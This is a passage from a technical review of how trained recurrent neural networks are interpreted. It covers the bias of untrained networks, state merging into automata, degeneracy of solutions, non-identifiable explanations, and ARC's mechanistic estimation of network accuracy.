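Two histories that end in the same $n$ symbols go through the same last $n$ updates. Their hidden states therefore end up at most $\rho^n D$ apart, where $D$ is the largest possible distance between two states.

Tiňo and colleagues report experiments with 16 units with values between 0 and 1, so $D$ is 4. Their initial weights lay between −0.5 and 0.5, which typically gives a $\rho$ of about 0.6. After ten shared symbols, the two hidden states are then within about 0.02 of each other, whatever symbols came before.

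A network with a single number shows what this does to the hidden states. Let

$$h_t = \tfrac13 h_{t-1} + \tfrac23 x_t,$$

with inputs of 0 and 1 and a starting state anywhere between 0 and 1. After two or more symbols, the hidden state always falls in one of four ranges:

| Last two symbols | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 to 0.11 |
| 1, 0 | 0.22 to 0.33 |
| 0, 1 | 0.67 to 0.78 |
| 1, 1 | 0.89 to 1 |

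Clustering would find these four clumps, and we could extract an automaton that remembers the last two symbols. But each clump also splits in two according to the third-to-last symbol, and so on without end, so the clumps form a fractal, a shape whose parts resemble the whole. *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2003) finds fractal clusters in the hidden states of networks with small initial weights, and bounds the clusters' dimension using the entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of the input.

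So clumps alone, like the nine that Hou and Zhou counted in their trained networks, are not evidence of learning. Grouping histories by something other than their endings is more telling. The histories 01011 and 11011 differ only in their first symbol, and the one-number network puts them less than 0.01 apart. A network that has learned parity must separate them, because the first contains three 1s and the second contains four.

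Gated networks start with a similar bias towards recent symbols. *Scalable Online Recurrent Learning Using Columnar Neural Networks* (2021) set the internal states of an untrained LSTM and an untrained GRU to 1 and fed in zeros for 20 steps. In networks without constant offsets, the hidden state was close to zero within five steps. The forget gate of an untrained network is about 0.5, so after ten steps only about a thousandth of the old memory is left. Large initial weights can instead make small differences grow, as in Kolen's examples.

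### Untrained networks as a baseline

An untrained network can predict text. Tiňo and colleagues feed it the training sequence, sort its hidden states into groups with k-means, and count which symbols follow each group. On a new sequence, they find the group that the current hidden state belongs to and predict the next symbol from that group's counts.

The result resembles a variable-length Markov model, which predicts the next symbol from the last few symbols and uses earlier ones only where they change the prediction. But the untrained network uses earlier symbols wherever many different histories in the data share a long ending, whether or not this improves the prediction.

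Tiňo and colleagues recommend this model as the "null" baseline for a trained network. They chose two test sequences, one from a chaotic laser and one from a language with deeply nested structure. Models with a short memory work well on the laser sequence, but no model with a fixed memory length can completely capture the nested structure of the language. Beating the baseline on the nested sequence is therefore better evidence that training added more than a memory for recent symbols.

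In *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén also describe echo state networks, whose recurrent weights stay random while training changes only the output layer. Such a network uses patterns in its hidden state that training never put there. A probe is similar, since it is also a trained readout from fixed hidden states. If a probe predicts a property of the last few symbols, it may do equally well on the untrained network.

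### Chunks before and after training

Wu and colleagues made this comparison for the 12-unit networks from their grafting experiments. They turned each hidden state into a string of 12 digits by assigning each unit's value to the nearest of a few clusters. They then joined states that often occurred in succession to form longer sequences, which they call chunks.

The text contained the words AB, ABCD and CDAB, with Es between them. The letter after CD was E if the word was ABCD and A if it was CDAB, so the network had to tell the two uses of CD apart.

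Over ten runs, the trained networks had more distinct hidden states and more recurring chunks than the untrained ones. The trained network's activity took about as many chunks to cover as there were words in the text. The untrained network's took fewer because it was more repetitive. Wu and colleagues conclude that training creates additional states to distinguish contexts.

The untrained networks also had recurring chunks, so only the difference between the trained and untrained networks can count as learned. It's also unclear what the extra states do. When Es surround the words, the letter before C is B in one use of CD and E in the other, so a memory of three letters is enough to separate them. Training may just have lengthened the network's memory for all letters. We could test this by checking whether the extra states separate the two uses of CD better than they separate histories with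 the same continuation.

The trained networks also had more chunks than the text had words. Wu and colleagues suggest that a network may have several chunks for the same word, but they acknowledge that the clustering may have used too many clusters.

### From a tree to a finite automaton

Van Rossem and Saxe followed the hidden states of a plain ReLU network with 100 units as it trained on streaming parity, using every string of up to ten symbols. They used ordinary gradient descent without any penalty on large weights, and started with weights about a tenth of the usual size. At regular points during training, they extracted an automaton by treating the hidden state after each training string as a state and merging states that were closer to each other than 1% of the hidden states' standard deviation.

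At first the automaton had few states and arbitrary outputs, because the small random weights left the hidden states close together. It then grew into a complete tree, which is the lookup table described in the first section. Around the time the training error reached zero, the branches began to merge, until every transition led to an existing state. The automaton was then finite, and the error dropped for strings of all lengths at once. Van Rossem and Saxe tested the network on strings of up to 10,000 symbols, a thousand times longer than any in training.

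During training, the number of states rises from few to many and then falls back towards few, so we can't tell from the number alone whether a network has been trained. But training changes which histories share a state. The untrained network groups histories because it hardly distinguishes between them, while the trained network groups those with the same parity.

The merging isn't due to the hidden states all shrinking together. The average distance between them increased throughout training.

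### When do two histories merge?

Gradient descent only reduces the error on the training strings, so it's not obvious why it should merge hidden states. Van Rossem and Saxe explain this using two histories that have the same target output, where the network already gets the first one right. Nearby hidden states produce similar outputs, so moving the second history's hidden state towards the first's brings its output closer to the target. This can be the fastest way to reduce the error.

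To make this precise, they model two hidden states that start a small distance $d$ apart. The training data contain $N$ continuations of both histories. Let $s$ be the average squared sensitivity of the outputs to the difference between the hidden states, and let $\delta$ be the average squared difference between the two histories' targets. Finally, let $r$ be the speed at which training moves the hidden states, divided by the speed at which it adjusts the outputs. The squared distance after training is then

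$$d_{\text{final}}^2 = \frac{A}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{A^2}{4} + N r \delta}, \qquad A = d^2 - N r s.$$

This is zero only if $\delta = 0$, meaning the targets agree on every continuation in the data, and $A$ is not positive, meaning there are enough continuations given how far apart the states started.

For example, if $d = 0.1$, $s = 0.001$, $r = 1$ and the targets always agree, then with 5 continuations $A$ is 0.005 and the states end up 0.07 apart. With 20 continuations, $A$ is −0.01 and the states merge. If the targets instead differ by 1 on one of the 20 continuations, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the formula gives a final distance of about 1, ten times the original. The approximation is rough at that distance, but the states clearly don't merge.

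The initial weights matter because they determine $d$. Let $G$ be the average factor by which one update shrinks the distance between two hidden states at the start of training, let $m$ be the length of the shorter history, and let $n$ be the length of the shortest continuation. Van Rossem and Saxe estimate that agreeing histories merge if

$$C < N\,G^{\,n-m},$$

where $C$ is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. In their data $n$ is 0, because a training string can end right after the history. Smaller weights make $G$ smaller and the right-hand side larger. Longer histories also merge more easily, although fewer continuations of them fit into ten symbols. If $G$ is 0.1, going from histories of length 3 to length 6 lowers $N$ from 255 to 31, but raises $G^{-m}$ from a thousand to a million.

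### How well does the theory fit?

All 103,460 pairs of histories that merged in the experiment agreed on every possible future output. This fits the theory but is a weak test of it, because the result would hold whatever caused the mergers. Merged histories get the same output, and in a network without training errors, that output is correct for both. The two histories must then have the same parity, and histories with the same parity agree on every continuation.

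The predictions about length, data and initial weights could more easily have failed. As predicted, mergers began only when the shorter history reached a certain length. Van Rossem and Saxe also varied the size of the training set and the scale of the initial weights. All the networks fitted their training data, but accuracy on strings of length 100 jumped from chance to 100% once the training set was large enough and the initial weights were small enough.

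They also argue that the learned automaton must equal the true one if the training data include every string up to length n, where n is the number of states in the true automaton. Parity's automaton has two states, so strings of up to two symbols would be enough. But the 42-state automaton from the first section, which fails only after twenty 0s in a row, agrees with parity on every string of up to ten symbols. The condition has to apply to the learned automaton instead. If each of its states can be reached by a training string of at most nine symbols, then the training data also cover every transition, and correct outputs on the training strings guarantee correct outputs at every length. The 42-state automaton doesn't meet this condition, because some of its states take many more than nine symbols to reach.

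Even among random strings of length 10,000, only about one in 210 would expose the 42-state automaton, which is a good reason to look at the merged states as well as the test scores. The long tests are useful for a different reason. The merged states are only almost identical, and if the small differences between them grew, as in some of Chung and colleagues' networks, the outputs could eventually go wrong.

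### Redundant states

The final automaton in van Rossem and Saxe's network has far more than the two states that parity needs. Histories that are too short don't merge, and some pairs of longer histories with the same parity also stay separate. Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that these pairs never came close enough during training for the attraction to merge them. The 2,047 training strings form 1,046,529 pairs with the same parity, so if the 103,460 mergers come from a single run, about one in ten of these pairs merged.

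A standard algorithm that merges equivalent states produced exactly the two-state automaton. The network therefore computes the right function but uses more states than it needs.

A small example is an automaton with five states: one for the empty history, one each for the histories 0 and 1, and *even* and *odd* for all longer histories. Its outputs always match those of the two-state version. But a probe on a network that implements it could tell the history 1 from the history 111, so it would be wrong to say that the network has only two internal states.

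Finding these redundant states requires examining the network's hidden states, because methods that use only its outputs miss them. $L^*$, for example, would return only *even* and *odd*. Van Rossem and Saxe think redundant states are also of interest to neuroscience, since they suggest that different animals may learn different but equivalent versions of an algorithm.

### What the merger theory leaves out

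The theory assumes that training can adjust each hidden state and output freely. In a real network they all depend on the same weights, so moving one hidden state also moves others. The theory also considers only two nearby states at a time, assumes that outputs change linearly between them, and ignores noise and penalties on large weights. The linear assumption held up reasonably well. For pairs that merged, the next term in the expansion was on average at most a tenth of the linear term.

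The basic version of the theory can't explain why a tree forms first, because in it agreeing states only move closer together. A second version lets the two states move at different speeds, so they can move apart before they merge. States of longer histories should move faster, because the network has applied its recurrent weights more often to produce them. As this predicts, pairs whose histories differed greatly in length were more likely to move apart first.

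Van Rossem and Saxe found similar behaviour in networks with tanh units, in networks with an output that jumps at zero, and on tasks from random automata with up to seven states. For the tanh units and the random tasks, they used even smaller initial weights than in the main experiment. This fits the theory, but it means these experiments don't show merging in networks with ordinary initial weights.

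Noise could be another cause of discrete states. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) reports that clusters resembling automaton states appear when training adds noise to the activations of the recurrent units. From any point in one cluster, a given symbol always led to the same next cluster. Van Rossem and Saxe's networks formed discrete states without added noise, so noise isn't necessary, but it may be a major cause in other networks.

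### Subtracting the initial weights

We can also look for the learned part directly in the weights. If we have saved the initial recurrent matrix, we can subtract it from the final one:

$$\Delta V = V_{\text{final}} - V_{\text{initial}}.$$

Everything in $\Delta V$ comes from training, but $\Delta V$ may not work as a mechanism on its own. In the one-number parity recurrence, an input of 1 multiplies the state by −1 and adds 1. If the multiplier started at 0.1, training changed it by −1.1. A network with −1.1 as its multiplier would go wrong, because its errors would grow by 10% at each step. The learned behaviour depends on the sum of the initial weight and the change.

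Training may also leave the recurrent matrix unchanged. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024) studies networks with fixed random weights, in which training adjusts only the constant offsets. A large negative offset keeps a ReLU unit switched off, so training can select which of the random units take part. Here $\Delta V$ is zero even though the network has learned its task. The comparison therefore has to include the offsets, the input weights and the output weights.

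Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, predict when training leaves a clear mark on the recurrent matrix. In their basic task, the network receives an input only at the first step and has a target only at the last. The strength of the learning signal is

$$\lambda = \frac{y^2}{a\,w^{T-2}\,b},$$

where $y$ is the size of the target, $T$ is the number of steps, and $a$, $w$ and $b$ set the initial variances of the input, recurrent and output weights.

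When $\lambda$ passes a critical value, the hidden states at different steps begin to align, and one eigenvalue of the recurrent matrix separates from the rest. The eigenvalues of a random matrix fill a disc around zero, so an eigenvalue well outside that disc is a sign of learning. With eight steps, halving $w$ makes $\lambda$ 64 times as large, so small initial weights favour learned structure. They also do so in van Rossem and Saxe's theory, although the two theories describe different effects.

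Below the critical value, no eigenvalue is separate from the rest, but the hidden states still differ from those of an untrained network. A network can therefore have learned something even if it has no outlier eigenvalue.

Bauer and colleagues also trained networks to produce a sine wave, with targets at only some of the steps. The recurrent network filled in the missing steps, and its matrix developed the pair of complex eigenvalues that rotates the state at the right speed. A network with separate weights for each step needed targets at more steps. Most of the mathematical results are for linear networks and very simple tasks, so we can't infer from them how large the outliers should be in a language model.

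### Structure that activity does not reveal

Some differences between networks have no effect on activity or outputs, but affect what the networks learn next. The simplest example has two weights, an input weight $m$ and an output weight $z$, and the output is $zm$ times the input. The networks with $(z, m) = (1, 1)$ and $(2, 0.5)$ give the same output for every input. If we train both to double their output, gradient descent changes the product $zm$ at a speed proportional to $z^2 + m^2$. This sum is 2 for the first network and 4.25 for the second, so the second starts to learn about twice as fast.

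*Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs* (Ger and Barak, 2026) extends this idea to recurrent networks. It starts with linear networks whose recurrent matrix has rank one, so the matrix can be written as $V = uv^\top/N$, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors and $N$ is now the number of units. With an input vector $m$ and an output vector $z$, the network's behaviour depends on only four overlaps (scaled dot products): $z^\top m$, $z^\top u$, $v^\top m$ and $v^\top u$. Six further numbers affect only learning: the overlaps $m^\top u$ and $z^\top v$, and the squared lengths of the four vectors.

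Two networks were built with the same first four numbers but different values for the others. Before training, their hidden activity and outputs were the same, even with noise added to the input. Training both networks on the same task made their outputs diverge. The error of one network stayed on a plateau for a while, but the other's did not.

These invisible numbers don't necessarily come from training. In the two-weight example, very small gradient steps leave $z^2 - m^2$ at its initial value, 0 in the first network and 3.75 in the second, however long we train them. Ger and Barak prove that their linear networks have a similar conserved quantity, a matrix determined by the initial weights. When they trained a network on one task, then another, then the first again, all ten numbers returned to their earlier values. The invisible structure depended on the initial weights and the current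 task, but did not depend on the second task.

Adding noise to the training targets made the conserved matrix drift, and the invisible numbers drifted with it, while the network's behaviour stayed almost the same. Such traces of past training appear more readily in nonlinear networks, even without noise. A structure in the final weights that has no effect on behaviour may therefore come from the initial weights or from an earlier stage of training, and we need saved copies of the weights to find out which.

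## What if several explanations fit the same network?

Ger and Barak's paired networks differed only in how they learned new tasks. Networks trained separately on the same task often differ more fundamentally, in the mechanisms they use to solve it, which is called degeneracy. A separate problem can arise within a single network, where the explanation is not identifiable because the evidence fits several equally well.

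A timing task illustrates degeneracy. The output must be 0 for ten steps and then 1 for ten steps. One network counts the steps, holds the count once it reaches 20, and outputs 1 whenever the count is above 10. Another turns a clock hand by 18 degrees per step and outputs 1 when the hand is past 180 degrees. Their outputs match for all 20 steps, but at step 21 the counter still outputs 1, while the clock outputs 0 because its hand has begun a second turn.

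The two-unit parity network illustrates the other problem. Its output is 1 when $r$ or $s$ is 1, so we could describe the output layer as "$r$ or $s$". We could also describe it as "exactly one of $r$ and $s$". These descriptions disagree only when both units are on, and no input turns both on, so both fit everything the network does, even though we know every weight. If we force both units to 1, the output is 2, which neither description predicts.

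### Waiting with slow points or with a cycle

In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) found both ways of keeping time in trained networks. In their simplest task, which resembles the one above, the network starts from a given state and must output 0 during a delay and 1 during a response period. They used 100 tanh units and a rank-two recurrent matrix so that they could draw the dynamics in a plane.

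With a 75-millisecond delay and a 50-millisecond response period, networks trained at low learning rates used slow points. The hidden state moved slowly past these points during the delay, then on to a region where the output is 1. At higher learning rates, the networks used a limit cycle, a closed loop that attracts nearby states. Both kinds of network gave the right outputs during the trial. After the trial, the slow-point networks settled into a constant state, while the limit-cycle networks repeated the whole sequence.

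A network can also change from one mechanism to the other during training. With a delay of 150 milliseconds, one network first formed a line of slow points, which later bent into a curve and finally became a limit cycle. Analyzing this network would have led to a different conclusion depending on when training stopped.

Two toy models help explain why the learning rate matters. The slow-point model is $dx/dt = x^2 + r$. When $r$ is small and positive, $x$ slows down near zero and takes about $\pi/\sqrt{r}$ units of time to get past. The limit-cycle model is $x = \sin(2\pi r t)$, which changes sign after $1/(2r)$ units of time. To double the delay, training has to quarter $r$ in the slow-point model but only halve it in the limit-cycle model, so slow points need finer adjustment. Kurtkaya and colleagues calculate that doubling a long delay lowers the largest usable learning rate by a factor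 of 16 to 32 for slow points and 4 to 8 for limit cycles.

They then trained over 35,000 networks without the rank restriction on a task with two possible cues, each requiring a response on its own output channel after the delay. Longer delays led to more limit cycles, as the toy models predict. When the networks also had to output zeros for a while after the response, slow-point solutions disappeared. In the 20-step example, the same requirement would rule out the counter, because its output stays at 1.

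Such differences also occur outside timing. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several internal structures for the same task and training objective, and recommends repeating the training to see which features arise by chance in a single run.

### Measuring the differences

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured degeneracy in 3,400 plain tanh networks. They used four tasks: remembering the last signal on each input channel, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, generating sine waves, and tracking a position from speed and direction. For each task, they trained 50 networks of 128 units from different random weights until the error fell below a set threshold, then repeated this with harder tasks, other network sizes and other training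 settings.

They compared the networks in three ways. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials (or only the delay, in the comparison task) and calculated the standard deviation of the networks' errors. For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule $A$ to each network's activity over time, after expanding the activity into more dimensions, and computed

$$d_{\text{dyn}} = \min_{C}\,\lVert A_1 - C A_2 C^{-1}\rVert,$$

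where $C$ can be any rotation or reflection. For weights, they compared the recurrent matrices after finding the best way to renumber the units:

$$d_{\text{weights}} = \min_{P}\,\lVert V_1 - P^\top V_2 P\rVert.$$

The table shows how the networks in a group changed as each factor increased. "Feature learning" is how much training changes the network's initial random features instead of using them as they are.

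| Factor increased | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Network size | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalty favouring low-rank or sparse weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

The result for network size holds when the strength of feature learning stays fixed. In ordinary training, larger networks tend to do less feature learning, which can make their dynamics less alike.

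The results for weights are harder to interpret than those for dynamics. In a tanh network, we can reverse the sign of all weights into and out of a unit without changing any output. For example, if two units excite each other with weights of 1, reversing the signs for one unit turns both weights into −1. The distance $d_{\text{weights}}$ between the two versions is 2.8, because renumbering the units can't undo the change of sign. With weights of 2, the distance would be 5.7. Huang and colleagues also found that harder tasks move the weights further from their initial values, so part of the increase in $d_{\text{weights}}$ for harder tasks may come from larger weights.

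The finding that harder tasks make dynamics more alike supports Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's contravariance principle, which holds that fewer solutions can satisfy a harder task. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) formalizes this idea for minimal networks. It proves that, with ReLU units or a smoothed version of them, minimal solutions to hard tasks must be related by a linear map. But trained networks are often far from minimal. Van Rossem and Saxe's parity network, for instance, had many more states than the two it needed.

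Networks with similar dynamics can still behave differently outside the training range. Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike, but their errors on trials longer than those in training varied more. Huang and colleagues suspect that overfitting is the cause, and leave open how dynamics and behaviour are linked.

### Solutions that ordinary training does not find

Even if 50 training runs agree, the task may have other solutions. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, searched for them with a method called Iterative Neural Similarity Deflation. They train a reference network in the usual way, then train a second network on the same task with the objective

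$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \lambda S,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $S$ measures how well a linear map can predict the reference network's activity from the new network's activity. A third network gets a penalty for resembling either of the first two, and so on.

Before comparing the networks, Qian and Pehlevan remove the part of the activity that the output layer reads, because two networks with the same correct outputs must share it. They base the penalty on how well the new network's activity predicts the reference network's, so any copy of the old solution would make $S$ high. If the prediction ran the other way, the new network could keep a copy and hide it among irrelevant activity.

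For comparison, they trained 40 ordinary networks on each of three tasks, with ten random seeds at each of four scales of initial weights. All of them found the solution already known from earlier work, while the penalised networks found others:

| Task | Ordinary networks | First penalised network |
|---|---|---|
| Add up whichever of two signals a cue selects | a line of fixed points for each cue | oscillations, with a differently shaped path for each cue |
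| Remember three bits | eight stable fixed points, arranged as a cube | oscillations, and no stable fixed point for any of the eight outputs |
| Remember an angle | a ring of fixed points | a memory that rotates during the delay |

Which solution a network learns also affects what probes can find. On the first task, a linear probe could read the cue from the ordinary networks with high accuracy, but reading it similarly well from the penalised network required a nonlinear probe.

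Qian and Pehlevan changed the noise and the timing to test whether these solutions really differed from the usual ones. The ordinary networks usually did better under the conditions they had trained on. But the first penalised network clearly outperformed them when noise was high and the networks had to hold the angle in memory for most of the trial, and it did much worse when the memory period was short. The comparison shows that other solutions exist, but with only two penalised networks per task, it gives little evidence of how many there are.

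A later paper, Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, shows why there is so much room for alternatives. A linear network receives a number and must output it after a delay $\tau$. With input weights $b$, output weights $c$ and recurrent matrix $V$, it solves the task if

$$c^\top e^{(V - I)\tau}\,b = 1.$$

For 100 units, this is one equation with 10,200 unknown weights. The solution with the smallest weights holds the number along a single direction, and gradient descent from small initial weights finds a solution close to it. The solutions with the least total activity are also the most sensitive to noise. They pass the number through a long chain of directions and amplify it so that it peaks around the time of the output.

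Agreement among ordinary networks may therefore reflect the training method rather than the task. Researchers who find a line attractor in one network cannot assume that another network with the same accuracy has one, particularly if it was trained with a different learning rate, penalty or trial length.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied the possible explanations of a single network. They used networks small enough to list these explanations, though the networks were feedforward rather than recurrent. The main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The same operation updates the parity at each step.

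Méloux and colleagues compared two common ways of finding an explanation. One is to find a circuit, a part of the network that does the task by itself, and then interpret its units. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 gave the right answer for every input. For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to label the units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the units' activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such labellings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

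The other way begins with a candidate algorithm and looks for its variables in the network. At least 56 formulas of AND, OR and NOT compute XOR with no more than three levels of gates. Méloux and colleagues tried two of them, using interchange interventions to test possible locations for each formula's variables. They found 159 alignments of variables to locations that passed perfectly, including some for each formula.

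As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first method. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

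These totals count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, so they overstate how many different ideas fit. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so there are few chances to refute a wrong labelling. An explanation of a recurrent network has to work for histories of every length, which should eliminate more candidates, but not all of them. For example, "$r$ or $s$" and "exactly one of $r$ and $s$" both fit every possible string.

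### Alignments that do the computing themselves

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the tests become even weaker when the alignment can be nonlinear. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, we can align any network with any algorithm if we allow any invertible map instead of the rotation that distributed alignment search normally learns.

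Suppose an untrained network ends in a different hidden state for each input string. The map can then identify the string from the state, calculate the string's parity, and store the result in one coordinate. When we swap this coordinate, the inverse map has to return a hidden state that produces the desired output, which it can do if such a state exists. The intervention then succeeds even though the map, rather than the network, has calculated the parity.

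In practice, too, Sutter and colleagues used nonlinear maps to reach over 80% interchange accuracy on small networks with random weights. They reached 100% on randomly initialised transformers from the Pythia family of language models, for the task of working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. They also aligned the algorithm for this task with small trained Pythia models that can't do it. As training went on, however, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the map may still indicate something about what the network has learned.

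The assumption that different inputs lead to different hidden states does not hold for every recurrent network. The two-unit parity network has only three hidden states, so no map can recover a long string from its hidden state. In van Rossem and Saxe's trained network, the merged states were almost, but not exactly, identical. A sufficiently powerful map could in principle use the remaining differences, although a little noise would hide them.

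### When outputs determine the weights

An older theorem seems to point the other way. Albertini and Sontag (1993), in *For neural networks, function determines form*, consider recurrent networks that run in continuous time and whose units all have the same nonlinear activation function. If two such networks give identical outputs for every input, they must have the same number of units and the same weights, apart from the order of the units and reversals of sign. In *Uniqueness of weights for recurrent nets*, Albertini and Sontag study networks that update in discrete steps as well, with the form

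$$h_t = \sigma(V h_{t-1} + U x_t), \qquad y_t = W h_t.$$

Changing the coordinates of a linear network, such as Foerster and colleagues' bracket counter, changes its weights but not its outputs. If each unit applies its own nonlinearity, most changes of coordinates also change the outputs.

The theorem's conditions exclude special cases, such as a unit with no effect on the output, because its weights could be anything. The two extra units in the padded network from the first section are examples. The result also depends on the activation function. In a ReLU network, we can double all the weights into a unit and halve all the weights out of it without changing the function. Phuong and Lampert, in *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks*, prove that for feedforward networks whose layers never get wider, such rescaling and the reordering of units are the only changes that always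 preserve the function.

The theorem doesn't contradict the studies of degeneracy. It applies to networks that agree on every input for every length of time, while the counter and the clock agree for only 20 steps. The inputs in the theorem are also real numbers, while a network that reads symbols receives only a few fixed vectors. Two networks can agree on every string of 0s and 1s and respond differently to an input of 0.5.

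The theorem also helps little when the outputs are only approximately equal. Suppose we write a linear network in two different coordinate systems. In both versions, we make the input weights a hundred times smaller and the output weights a hundred times larger, and give every unit a tanh. If the hidden values were at most 1 before, they are now at most 0.01, where tanh differs from a straight line by about 0.003%. Over short sequences, the two networks give almost the same outputs, although their weights may look completely different. If our measurement error is slightly larger than the difference between their outputs, we cannot tell which set of weights is right.

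Méloux and colleagues had all the weights from the start, so knowing the weights exactly would not solve their problem. The weights determine what the network computes at every step, but not which parts to group into a variable, what to call that variable, or which details to leave out.

### Ways to choose between explanations

If two explanations predict different outputs for some input, we can test them by running the network on that input. For example, running Kurtkaya and colleagues' networks past the end of the trial distinguishes slow points from limit cycles. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) applied this approach more widely, testing how networks extrapolate beyond their training and linking the results to particular dynamical structures and algorithms. But no input can distinguish the two descriptions of the parity network's output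 layer, because no input turns on both units.

Another option is to restrict the maps. Sutter and colleagues' result no longer applies if we allow only linear maps, but then we may miss patterns that a network stores nonlinearly, such as the onion code found by Csordás and colleagues. Their nonlinear map had a specific form, so its success is much more convincing than the success of a map that can take any form. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for a better fit. At a minimum, the same kind of map should do much worse on an untrained network.

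We could also choose the simplest explanation, though this may not narrow the choice to one. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Which explanation is simplest also depends on what we measure. In the linear memory task, preferring small weights favours a single lasting direction, while preferring low activity favours a long chain. Description length, the number of bits needed to write an explanation down, is a more general measure, but it depends on the language we write in.

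Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, instead test whether two networks share an explanation, without having to identify it. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this, they make altered versions of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task. They then check whether each altered version's hidden states are more similar to those of its original or to those of the other network. If the explanations are equivalent, the two results should be about equally common, which gives a score of 1. The score is 0 if the altered versions are always more similar to their own originals.

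They tried this on transformers built by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the task with two people in a sentence, it averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the GPT-2 and Pythia families, and 0.13 between them. Earlier studies had found that the two families' circuits differ.

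The method could save work if one explained network turned out to be equivalent to many others, but Sun and Toneva did not test it on recurrent networks. It also requires knowing which components don't matter, and that would depend on which of Méloux and colleagues' 85 circuits one chose. Because the method measures similarity with linear maps, two networks that run the same algorithm but encode their states differently could count as different.

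Finally, we could accept that several explanations are valid. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view, in which an explanation only needs to predict the network's behaviour or help us control it. Defenders of distributed alignment search responded similarly to the objection that it can use dormant directions, arguing that its explanations still predict and control what the network does. For someone who only feeds strings to the parity network, it makes no difference whether the output layer computes "$r$ or $s$" or "exactly one of $r$ and $s$". But anyone who might run a timing network for a 21st step needs to know whether it uses a counter or a clock. So on the pragmatic view, we should state the range of inputs and interventions for which an explanation has to work.

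## How completely has any trained recurrent network been explained?

The most complete explanations so far are of very small networks. Foerster and colleagues accounted for all 35 dimensions of their bracket counter's hidden state, and van Rossem and Saxe reduced their parity network to a two-state automaton. Both networks take inputs from a small set of symbols and follow a rule that a finite automaton can implement. Networks that take real numbers as input are harder to explain, and it's less clear what would count as a complete explanation.

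The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment, has proposed a definition of fully understanding a network and a set of test cases. The test cases, published in January 2026 as *AlgZoo*, are RNNs and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest it has studied in depth has 432 parameters, and ARC has not fully explained it.

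### Estimating accuracy without running the network

For ARC, explaining a trained network means producing a *mechanistic estimate* of how well it performs, deduced from the weights rather than generalised from sample runs. For example, if a ReLU unit's input is drawn from the standard normal distribution, calculus gives its average output as $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. Averaging many random draws would give roughly the same number, but we wouldn't learn why it is 0.40.

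ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference between sampling and deductive estimation with a network that outputs 1 on each of the first hundred inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimated average output close to 1. Suppose a deductive method starts from an argument that the average should be 0 and uses no other information about the network's structure. The hundred tested cases raise its estimate only to $100/2^n$ for $n$-bit inputs. A deductive estimate of 1 would require a reason that also applies to the untested inputs.

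A mechanistic estimate can be very crude. If a network chooses between ten positions, "10% accuracy" is a mechanistic estimate that takes no analysis at all. ARC therefore compares each estimate with random sampling at the same computational cost. If a network's true accuracy is $p$ and we run it on $k$ random inputs, the mean squared error of the measured accuracy is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k}.$$

For the 432-parameter network, $p$ is 0.953, so a thousand runs typically give an error of about 0.7 percentage points. Each run takes about 2,900 multiplications, or about 2.9 million for all thousand. A deductive method that uses the same number should therefore also come within about 0.7 points.

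ARC conjectures that this is always possible, given a suitable explanation that is not much longer than the list of weights, and calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle. Because an explanation could simply contain the answer to a single question, ARC requires the same explanation to work for many questions about the network, with the error averaged over a random choice of question.

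The practical motive is to estimate the probability of rare events. Suppose a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating its probability by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which takes about three million runs.

The explanation doesn't have to make sense to a person, as long as an algorithm can use it. ARC expects that it could be as large as the network and just as hard to read, so meeting the standard wouldn't necessarily give us a readable list of the network's patterns. But if a proposed list gives a worse estimate than a few dozen random runs, it must be missing something that matters.

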